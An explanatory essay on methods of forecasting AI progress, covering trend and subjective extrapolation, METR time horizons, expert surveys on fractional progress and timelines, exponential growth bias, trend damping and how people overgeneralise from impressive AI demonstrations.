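# Subjective and Trend Extrapolation in Forecasting AI Progress, and How to Judge AI Impressiveness

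## What are subjective extrapolation and trend extrapolation?

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do at some later date, or of when they will first be able to do a particular thing. Governments use such forecasts to plan, and AI companies use them to set research goals. Many forecasts are made by extrapolation, in which the forecaster looks at how AI has changed so far and projects that change into the future. In subjective extrapolation, the forecaster projects from a personal judgement of how capable AI seems or how far it has come. In trend extrapolation, the forecaster fits a curve to a measured series, such as test scores over several years, and extends the curve.

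A programmer is extrapolating subjectively when they notice that this year's coding assistant makes mistakes half as often as last year's and expect it to need no supervision in two more years. Plotting error rates for ten successive assistants and extending the line is trend extrapolation. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts all extrapolation from past capabilities with reasoning from first principles, for instance from the computing power of the human brain.

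### What each method carries forward

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Karnofsky observes that AI has not advanced like a school pupil, passing a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to research worthy of a Nobel Prize. If it had, anyone could estimate a rough date for the last step. But AI was superhuman at chess by 1997, long before it could reliably tell a picture of a dog from one of a cat. So people rely on their own sense of how far along the field is, which varies a great deal even among specialists. Karnofsky had often seen one AI researcher call a new result huge while another called it a minor advance, and could think of no way to label the vertical axis of a chart of "AI impressiveness" that experts would not dispute.

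A personal sense of progress can still be informative. The forum post *My AI Predictions for 2027* bases its sceptical forecast on long use of language models for real coding work, and compares the resulting intuition to a mechanic's ear for a faulty engine. The mechanic is probably right but cannot say why. The post acknowledges that the same is true of its own predictions, which it calls guesses. Such intuition is hard for a reader to rely on because another programmer with equal experience may have a different one.

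Trend extrapolation needs a quantity measured several times in the same way. Karnofsky gives the example of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2020, few people felt that a global emergency was coming, but case counts were growing exponentially, and anyone who extended the curve could see the risk. For AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the series that researchers usually extend: the computing power used in training, the efficiency of algorithms, and scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems.

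Researchers call a benchmark saturated when AI systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% for several leading models by 2024, close to the roughly 90% that human experts reach. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Scores then level off because of the test's ceiling, and a forecaster who took this for a slowdown in AI would be mistaken.

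One way to postpone the ceiling is to measure how long a task an AI system can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, does this mainly with software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the system runs. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest 50% horizon doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

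### Where judgement and measurement mix

A forecast can use numbers and still be a subjective extrapolation. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers to a date a century or more away. His arithmetic was explicit, but the numbers he extrapolated were the experts' judgements. Trend extrapolation also requires judgement, because the forecaster has to choose the data series, the starting year and the shape of the curve, and decide whether the quantity on the chart is the one that matters. The difference is that other people can see these choices and redo the calculation with different ones.

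In practice, many forecasters start from a trend and then adjust it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such adjustment in detail. In January 2026, the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours.

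The adjustment went in the right direction but was, by Cotra's own reckoning, far too small. The revised guess also relied much more on judgement than the original, because METR's task collection was nearly saturated and the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra drew partly on other evidence, such as agents writing a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. METR has since marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Forecasters extending the series today therefore have to rely more on personal judgement than in 2025.

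### What makes a result impressive

Much subjective extrapolation begins with a striking result. Impressiveness here means an observer's judgement of how much ability a result shows, given what the observer expected and how hard the task is for people. This judgement can be divided into three parts: how hard the task is for a person, how far the result exceeded expectations, and how much general ability it seems to show. This is a working distinction with no standard scale, and people's actual reactions mix the three parts. Still, a result can be high on one and low on another. Multiplying two thirty-digit numbers is very hard for a person, but a computer that does it surprises nobody and shows nothing about its other abilities. Telling dogs from cats is trivial for a child, yet for decades a program that did it reliably would have astonished AI researchers.

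Human difficulty is a natural measure of how hard a task is, and people use it even where it does not fit. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes two experiments on this. In one, Dreyfuss and Raux found that people project human notions of difficulty onto language models. In the other, Vafa and colleagues asked people to predict an agent's performance on one task from its performance on another. The predictions were good for humans but poor for language models.

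Surprise at an AI result depends on the observer at least as much as on the AI. Someone who last tried a chatbot two years ago will be amazed by a result that a daily user expected, and both may describe their reaction as a fact about AI.

General ability is the hardest part to judge. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be closely correlated, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence to the contrary. They were overestimating a real correlation. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. But a single model's abilities can still be very uneven. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An impressive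 result in one kind of work is therefore some evidence of ability in other kinds, but weaker evidence than it seems.

### Three forecasts from one observation

Suppose the longest task an AI system can manage grows from 30 minutes to 1 hour in six months. One forecaster expects the task length to grow by another half hour every six months, while a second expects it to double every six months. If *n* is the number of six-month periods after the 1-hour measurement, the first forecaster predicts 1 + 0.5*n* hours and the second predicts 2<sup>*n*</sup> hours.

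| Months after the 1-hour measurement | Half an hour more each time | Doubling each time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 18 | 2.5 hours | 8 hours |
| 24 | 3 hours | 16 hours |

Both curves pass through both measurements, so the data give no reason to prefer either. After two years the forecasts differ by a factor of more than five. The predicted dates differ even more. The doubling forecaster expects to wait about two years and eight months for a task of 40 hours, a normal working week, while the steady-gain forecaster expects to wait 39 years.

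One more measurement could in principle separate the forecasts, which are 1.5 and 2 hours after six months, but it would have to be more precise than the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. A longer series of measurements would help more. METR compared several curves on models released between early 2019 and March 2025 and found that steady doubling fitted much better than a straight line.

A third forecaster, who has watched the same system, says that it went "from weak intern to decent intern", so a good junior researcher should come next. This forecast may be shrewd, but it includes no task or date, so two years later its defenders and its critics could both claim to have been right.

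OpenAI has used a label much like "decent intern". In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026, and that month the company announced that it had succeeded. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), the company meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is much more specific than "decent intern", but it doesn't say how often the system has to succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents on research tasks. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are consistent with the announcement,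 since a system can complete some three-day tasks while failing at most three-hour ones. An outsider can also extrapolate from them and check the forecast next year.

We can learn whose forecasts deserve trust only by checking them. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely come true. The two forecasters with curves can turn out wrong, but nobody can assess their calibration because they gave no probabilities. Calibration can be assessed from percentiles like Cotra's once there are enough such forecasts. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions, and it is uncertain whether their skill carries over to AI. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed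 substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion.

### The same evidence, different dates

The invented case closely resembles a real one involving METR's data. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues asked when AI agents might carry out week-long projects. The answer was the late 2020s if the seven-month doubling time held, or late 2026 to early 2027 if the faster pace of recent models persisted. Both forecasts extend the same chart and differ only in how many of its data points the forecaster chooses to include.

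The choice of scale can matter as much. The research group Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that gives each model a single score, estimated statistically from results on many benchmarks. AI progress climbs fairly steadily on that index but shoots upward on a chart of time horizons in hours. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself. For example, the step from five hours to twelve is a bigger advance in hours than all earlier progress combined, but it is only about one and a quarter doublings. People who call a new model a "big leap" are also choosing a scale, usually without noticing.

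Trend extrapolations also depend on which tasks are counted. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, compares forecasts built on METR's series with OpenAI's published figures on its own research work. It finds that real-world horizons are much shorter, and grew much more slowly from June to October 2026, than the forecasts implied. This is a serious objection to using METR's chart as a measure of everyday work, and METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs. The objection is weaker when applied to the long-run pace, because the data cover only a few months at one company.

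In November 2026, METR concluded in a report that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic had redacted the most important data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the disagreement over the following weeks. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Most people in the AI safety community still thought the gravest risks were more likely a few years away, and one sceptic replied that the report was "missing too much" to support such conclusions. Cotra agreed that the debate most urgently needed more and better evidence.

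## What follows when experts estimate how far AI has come?

Few experts can say when AI will match people at everything, because the question concerns the far future and many fields they have never worked in. Robin Hanson instead asks them how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield has covered over a given number of past years. He then uses simple arithmetic to turn this share, called fractional progress, into a date.

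Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), describes a visit to a conference on probability in AI, a field Hanson had worked in two decades earlier. The most impressive demonstration was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences as true and 7.9% as picking out something important in the video. Hanson admired this, given how hard the problem was, and guessed that the field had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with as much experience roughly agreed. Hanson concluded that, at that rate, human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps many centuries.

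### From a share to a date

If a subfield has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years, then at the same pace the whole distance takes *T*/*f* years. Since *T* of those years have already passed, the time left is

*T*/*f* − *T* = *T*(1 − *f*)/*f*.

An expert who says AI has come 5% of the way in twenty years therefore implies another 380 years, and one who says 10% implies another 180. The forecasts differ by two centuries, yet it is hard to see how anyone could tell 5% from 10% of a distance that has no units. The forecast is most sensitive to changes in *f* when *f* is small, because *f* is in the denominator. Moving from 4% to 6% takes 167 years off the forecast, while moving from 49% to 51% takes off less than two.

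The formula also assumes a constant pace. Suppose instead that each decade brings twice as much progress as the one before. If a subfield has come 5% of the way to human level in twenty years, it made a third of that progress in the first decade and two-thirds in the second. If the pattern continues, its total rises to about 12% after thirty years, 25% after forty and 52% after fifty, and it reaches human level during the sixth decade.

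| Share covered in 20 years | Years left at a constant pace | Years left if progress doubles each decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 62 |
| 5% | 380 | 39 |
| 10% | 180 | 30 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 |

In the right-hand column, an expert's uncertainty between 5% and 10% changes the date by only about ten years. The date depends far more on whether progress is speeding up than on the exact percentage.

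### Hanson's sample and the 2016 survey

Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson asked the question of about 15 experts, most of whom he met at conferences and workshops. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists their answers. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing. Aaron Dollar, who works on robotic grasping, said less than 1%. Hanson wanted them to judge each field as people understood it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define a field around whatever went well.

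AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* converts these answers into dates for human-level AI (HLAI). The median is 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. That median comes from an answer of 5% in 2012, which implies 380 more years from 2012.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and said for how many years. They then estimated how far the area had come since they started, as a fraction of the distance from where it stood then to where software would perform its tasks about as well as people. *T* therefore differed for each person. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, excluding those that put an area already at or beyond human level. The median implied date was 2056. That is 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the wait that Hanson's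 sample implied.

### Why the answers are so far apart

Acceleration is part of the explanation. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area was speeding up. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that most respondents said the same in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. So a forecast that extends these experts' estimates at a constant pace contradicts what most of them observed.

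Hanson's sample was more divided, with four experts reporting acceleration, three a steady pace and two a slowdown. All three reports of a steady pace came in 2012, though, while the reports of acceleration came between 2014 and 2016. Three of the four experts who reported acceleration had noticed it only in the previous few years, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was spreading through the field.

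The two surveys also reached different people. Hanson asked only those with at least twenty years in their field. Just eight of the 2016 respondents had that much experience, and their answers imply a median of 142 years, compared with 86 years for the 38 with ten years or more and 24 years for the 69 with less than ten. Experience therefore seems to account for much of the gap, though eight people is a very small sample. AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may have seen only the fast recent years, while veterans average in the slow ones, or that newcomers may think recent advances are bigger than they are.

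The formula could produce the same pattern even if neither reason holds. Suppose a researcher with five years in the field, the median in the 2023 survey, says that the field has come 15% of the way. The implied wait from 2020 is 24 years. If a researcher with twenty years' experience says 12%, the implied wait is about 143 years. Their estimates of the share are close, so almost all of the difference comes from *T*. If people tend to pick a modest-sounding fraction whatever the period, newcomers will get early dates and veterans late ones even if they all see the field the same way.

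The experts also had no common measure of progress, just as Karnofsky's chart of "AI impressiveness" had no labelled axis. Boi Faltings said in 2013 that AI had surpassed human ability twenty years earlier at constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that meet a list of conditions, such as a timetable without clashes). In 2015 Francesca Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, put progress at 10% and slowing. Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20% for language implies human-level ability in 2093. Three years later Henry Kautz's estimate for language was 10%, which implies 2196, even though he had noticed an acceleration. Peter Norvig told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, which is informative but can't be used in the formula.

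The last assumption is that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. AI Impacts acknowledges that a few subfields might be enough, or that an essential one might not exist yet. In the 2016 answers, people who named machine learning as a whole implied a median of 32 years, and people who named a narrow subfield implied 44. One would expect the reverse, since AI that matched people across all of machine learning would presumably match them in each part of it.

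### The forecasts in late 2026

A field that advances 5% in twenty years should have gained another 3.5% in the fourteen years since Hanson's post. In that time, AI has gone from producing mostly false captions to describing videos, translating, answering open-ended questions and working through analogies with a single model. OpenAI's agents succeed at nearly half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Robotic grasping has improved more slowly, and abilities remain uneven everywhere. But a wait of several centuries is no longer a serious forecast for the subfields that deal with language and reasoning.

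The experts may still have been right that natural language processing had covered a small part of the distance by 2012. Their mistake may have been to expect the next decades to resemble the previous two. The assumption that subfields would advance separately also proved largely wrong. Many of them reached their present level because large neural networks trained on general data took over much of their subject matter, not through two more decades of work on their own methods.

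Some estimates still can't be graded because it is unclear what they were measuring. In 2017 Thore Husfeldt said the field had come less than 0.5% of the way to "human understandable explanation", which implies a wait of almost 4,000 years. This could mean explaining a subject clearly to a person, which chatbots do every day, or an AI system giving the true reasons for its own decisions, which is still far off. Only 20% of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed thought it more likely than not that users would be able to learn those reasons by 2028.

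The 2016 median of 2056 is thirty years away and could still prove too early or too late. The least experienced respondents, whose answers imply 2044, have so far been closest to the pace of events. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because much of their early date may come from a small *T*.

### Why people underestimate growth

Most of Hanson's experts had watched their field for decades, and those who answered in 2012 saw no acceleration. They may have been right, but people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. Psychologists have known about this error, called exponential growth bias, since the 1970s.

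In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue an exponential series by intuition. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants estimated less than half the correct value, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it. A typical series from this research is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later the series reaches about 22,000.

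Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), describe the errors with a simple model in which people correctly multiply at each step, but by far too small a factor. If the true series grows by a factor of e<sup>*b*</sup> at each step, people continue it by a factor of roughly *α*e<sup>*βb*</sup>, where *α* is a general willingness to give large numbers and *β* is the share of the exponent that people take into account. For most participants in 1975, *β* was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.20, someone continuing the series above would multiply by 1.22 at each step and arrive at about 400 instead of 22,000.

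More data can make this worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same growth, from 3 to 148, as three, five or seven numbers. The students who saw seven numbers gave forecasts about a third as high as those who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this, on the theory that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring values, which are smaller when the same growth is divided into more steps. For the same reason, a researcher who reads about every new model may sense less growth than a colleague who checks every two years, though nobody has tested this for AI.

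People can know about exponential growth bias and still underestimate exponential growth. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) reports an experiment with 227 participants, nearly all of them Swiss university students, in March 2020, when the news was full of warnings about exponential growth. Participants imagined a country with 974 infections and estimated the number after 30 days. The right answer was about a million. Those who read that infections grew by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000, while those who read that infections doubled every three days, which is the same rate, gave a median of 256,000. Over 80% in each group believed that most other participants had guessed too low. People with advanced training in mathematics show the bias too, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of this research.

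Changing how growth is presented improves people's estimates more than warnings do. Doubling times, which METR uses for its time horizons, seem to give people a better feel for growth than percentages. Timmers and Wagenaar found that people did much better with shrinking series, such as when population growth is shown as a fall in the land available per person. The 2021 experiment in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that people underestimated growth most on linear chart scales. Their estimates came close to the target on logarithmic scales, where equal steps represent equal multiplication.

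These experiments all concern the future, but fractional progress is a judgement about the past. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), a study from the same month as Schonger and Sele's, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they understated the growth by 45.7%. An AI expert who remembers twenty years in this way will attribute too much progress to the early years and too little to the recent ones, and will report a steady pace when the field was speeding up. Five days of case counts are very different from two decades of research, so this is only a possible explanation of Hanson's early answers.

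### Trend damping

A forecast below the trend line isn't always a mistake. In the experiments on exponential growth, the researchers usually told participants to assume that growth would continue. Real forecasters have no such guarantee, and they tend to expect trends to weaken. Their forecasts fall below rising trends and above falling ones, a pattern psychologists call trend damping. It appears even with straight lines, where difficulty with exponential growth can't be the cause. In an early experiment, reported in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, Lawrence and Makridakis (1989) gave 350 business students 18 series to forecast and found that the students responded to trends differently from a simple statistical regression.

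Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested three explanations for why people damp trends, meaning they forecast less change than the trend implies. People might start from the last value and adjust too little for the trend, drift towards the average of the trends they had seen in the same experiment, or have learned from life that trends usually flatten out. In the first experiment, 662 participants looked at charts of a company's sales over 50 periods and predicted the next eight. They damped most of the steep trends but predicted more growth than the trend implied for the flattest curves, which too little adjustment cannot explain. The same curve also received lower forecasts when the other curves in the session were flatter, which fits the second explanation. A second experiment, with straight lines and payment for accuracy, gave similar results.

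In the third experiment each participant saw only one series, so their forecasts could not drift towards an average of several. People still damped steep trends and, to a lesser degree, exaggerated shallow ones. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people learn from their everyday environment what growth is normal and pull every forecast towards it. This pull was stronger when the data were noisier.

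These expectations are often sound. Populations, tumours and new technologies tend to grow quickly at first and then level off as they run into limits. Early on, this growth looks just like exponential growth. Harvey and Reimers cite a forecasting competition that compared statistical methods on 1,001 real series. Formulas that damped the trend, as the participants did by instinct, improved forecasts over longer periods. A later competition with 3,003 series confirmed the result.

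Whether to damp a trend in AI depends on what the series measures. Damping is right for benchmark scores, which have a ceiling. A time horizon has no ceiling, and in Cotra's case from early 2026, even a forecast above the trend line turned out far too low. The competitions show that damping improves accuracy on average across thousands of mostly economic series, but not whether it does so for a series whose growth has recently sped up. A forecaster can first calculate on paper where the trend leads if it continues, and then separately estimate how likely it is to slow down. A low number that comes straight from intuition may reflect a considered view about limits or just the tendency to underestimate growth (a *β* of 0.20), and the forecaster may not know which.

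### How the wording changes the date

An alternative to estimating fractional progress is to ask experts for a date directly. AI Impacts did both in 2016, and the median direct answer was also 36 years from 2020. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the direct answers depend heavily on the question.

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level performance in two ways. Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when all occupations would become fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than humans. Both groups were told to consider only whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The table shows the years by which the combined answers gave each outcome a 50% chance. The 2016 survey's date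 for occupations comes from Alexander's essay on these surveys, *Through a Glass Darkly*.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The date for all occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for all tasks, or earlier, but in each survey it is more than sixty years later. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier. That shift was much smaller than the 69-year difference between the two wordings in 2023.

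Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last automated, before they gave a date for all occupations. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation", or may have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

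A subtler change, to the format of the question, also had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Neither format is known to be more accurate.

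Alexander suggests that most of these researchers, who might work on computer vision or robot arms, had never formed a view and made up an answer on the spot. He compares this to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". Such changes in wording affect only people without firm opinions. Researchers without a firm view may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as the thirty years that, according to an old joke, always separate us from advanced AI. From 2016 to 2022, the predicted dates for specific milestones slipped by a median of three years, halfway between the zero expected if researchers kept to the same dates and the six expected if they kept to the same distance from the present. Many of the 2022 dates then proved far too late. If experts choose years this way, they may well choose fractions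 this way too, which would help explain why newcomers and veterans got such different dates from the 2016 survey.

One remedy is to report a range instead of a single median. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers about tasks and occupations and recommends reporting two points, a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This shows the uncertainty, but not which question wording better captures what the experts believe.

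More careful definitions bring their own complications. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on LEAP, a panel of experts that the institute surveys repeatedly. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median date was 2050.

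Strictly speaking, this is a forecast of the panel's opinion. An expert who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will argue about it until 2045 should answer 2045. Even specialists can easily miss this distinction. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report because of an error over a question framed this way.

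## How should one judge an impressive AI demonstration?

Whether experts give a date or a share of the distance covered, they rely largely on what they have seen AI systems do. This is evidence of performance, meaning that a system completed a certain task on a certain occasion. But the experts want to judge competence, which is the ability to do the task reliably and in different versions, along with the related tasks that a person who could do it would normally manage. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long argued that people infer competence from performance far too readily.

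### From performance to competence

Brooks writes in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that when people see an AI system perform a task, they immediately estimate its general ability in related areas, usually much too high. They assume the machine has the abilities they would expect of a person who had done the same thing.

With people, this inference works well. Someone who can play a tune on a toy piano can almost certainly put a shirt into a washing machine. People have similar bodies and senses and pick up the same everyday skills as children, so one ability is good evidence of many others. An AI system can have one without the rest. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis put nine language models in charge of a simulated humanoid robot. As Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra,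 had no trouble with a toy piano, but none of the nine got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in the rack. (That easy tasks for people are often hard for machines is known as Moravec's paradox.)

People judge machines this way partly because they have little else to go on. *Position* (2024), a paper on claims about artificial general intelligence, cites psychological research showing that people reason about an unknown agent from what they know best, themselves and other people. AI experts do it too, and the field's vocabulary encourages them, according to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Researchers speak of machines that learn, read and understand, and when a machine scores high on a reading test, headlines say that computers read better than people. Some systems earned such scores by using statistical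 patterns in the test that lead to the right answer without the skill being tested.

Brooks adds that most successful AI systems have a person who makes up for their mistakes. The user of a search engine picks the one useful result from a page of poor ones, and the owner of a Roomba lifts it out of trouble by the handle. People can see this help but forget to allow for it. Some companies hide the human help their systems need. Brooks describes an online seller's supermarkets without checkouts, where remote workers in India spent an hour or more per customer watching video to work out what was in the basket.

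A demonstration is also likely to miss rare events. In chess, nothing can happen outside the rules, so faster computers and deeper search were eventually enough to beat every human player. Driving is less predictable. Human drivers handle blizzards, tumbleweed and loose sheets of styrofoam with abilities they did not learn from driving, while a system without those abilities needs training for each kind of event. Suppose that 10,000 kinds of odd event each affect one taxi trip in a million. Together they affect one trip in a hundred, so a demonstration of 50 trips has a 60% chance of including none of them.

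A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how a rare event can expose a system's reliance on hidden human help. It put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Brooks (2026) recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked busy junctions. A passenger who had taken a hundred smooth rides would have had no reason to expect this.

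### The opposite error

Brooks has also made the reverse mistake. In his essay on his three laws, written about two years into the boom in large language models, he wrote that these models "cannot reason at all". In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that a model had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. The same model had already helped to solve problems long open to mathematicians. In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof came via Anthropic's model Claude, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

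Brooks could reply that these models still don't do what people do when they reason, and he may be right. But he objected to the word "reasoning" because he thought using it led to "gross failures in predicting how well the technology will work". In mathematics, at least, forecasts that assumed the models "cannot reason at all" have been much less accurate than forecasts that took the word at face value.

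People can generalise too far from an AI's failure as easily as from its success. When Brooks first used ChatGPT, for work on a compiler, it gave him detailed instructions for calling library functions that did not exist. A human programmer who did this would be incompetent or dishonest, and nobody would expect them to prove a theorem. But in a language model, the same fault is a poor guide to its other abilities.

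His predictions with specific dates have held up much better. On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a long list of them, covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many state that something will happen no earlier than a given year. He predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would arrive no earlier than 2023 and would come from work already in print. Language models fit that description, although he admits he had no idea it would be them. In January 2026 he concluded that the list had held up well and that he had been "a little too optimistic". For example, he had allowed that a laboratory might demonstrate, by 2025, a robot that carries a parcel from a van to just inside a front door, but nobody has shown one.

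In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-year update, Brooks (2026) scored seven more predictions before their dates arrived. One was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo was in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he is very likely right.

The format makes Brooks's record look better, though, because "no earlier than 2028" can fail only if the thing happens sooner. A forecaster who expected nothing ever to happen would pass every time. Brooks also decides what counts. He does not regard Waymo's taxis as truly driverless, because remote staff can give them commands and gig workers come out to shut doors that passengers leave open. He is candid about this, calls it "hemming and hawing", and relaxed the definition for the prediction about 50 cities. His record is still strong on how slowly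 robots and vehicles reach ordinary homes and streets, a subject he knows from decades of building and selling robots. It lends little support to his general claims about what language models cannot do. He himself wrote in January that coding assistants, which are built on such models, had made real progress, though in what he considers a narrow field.

### How people generalise from an AI's answers

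In both errors, the observer infers something they haven't seen from something they have. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured this inference directly in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers call the rule that leads from the observed answer to the revised estimate the human generalisation function. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in mathematics, literature, law, business and other subjects.

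For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict many of them. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that a person would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. This greater weight on mistakes fits how Brooks reacted to language models.

The abilities of real models did not follow the pattern people expected. Llama-2, a 2023 model, worked out an economic quantity correctly but then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of football players who swapped positions but failed on an almost identical puzzle.

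A more capable model can therefore give worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do only arithmetic. Its users realise this and ask it only arithmetic questions, so all its answers are right. Another model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. Its users reasonably assume that it can do all three. If they ask equal numbers of each kind of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

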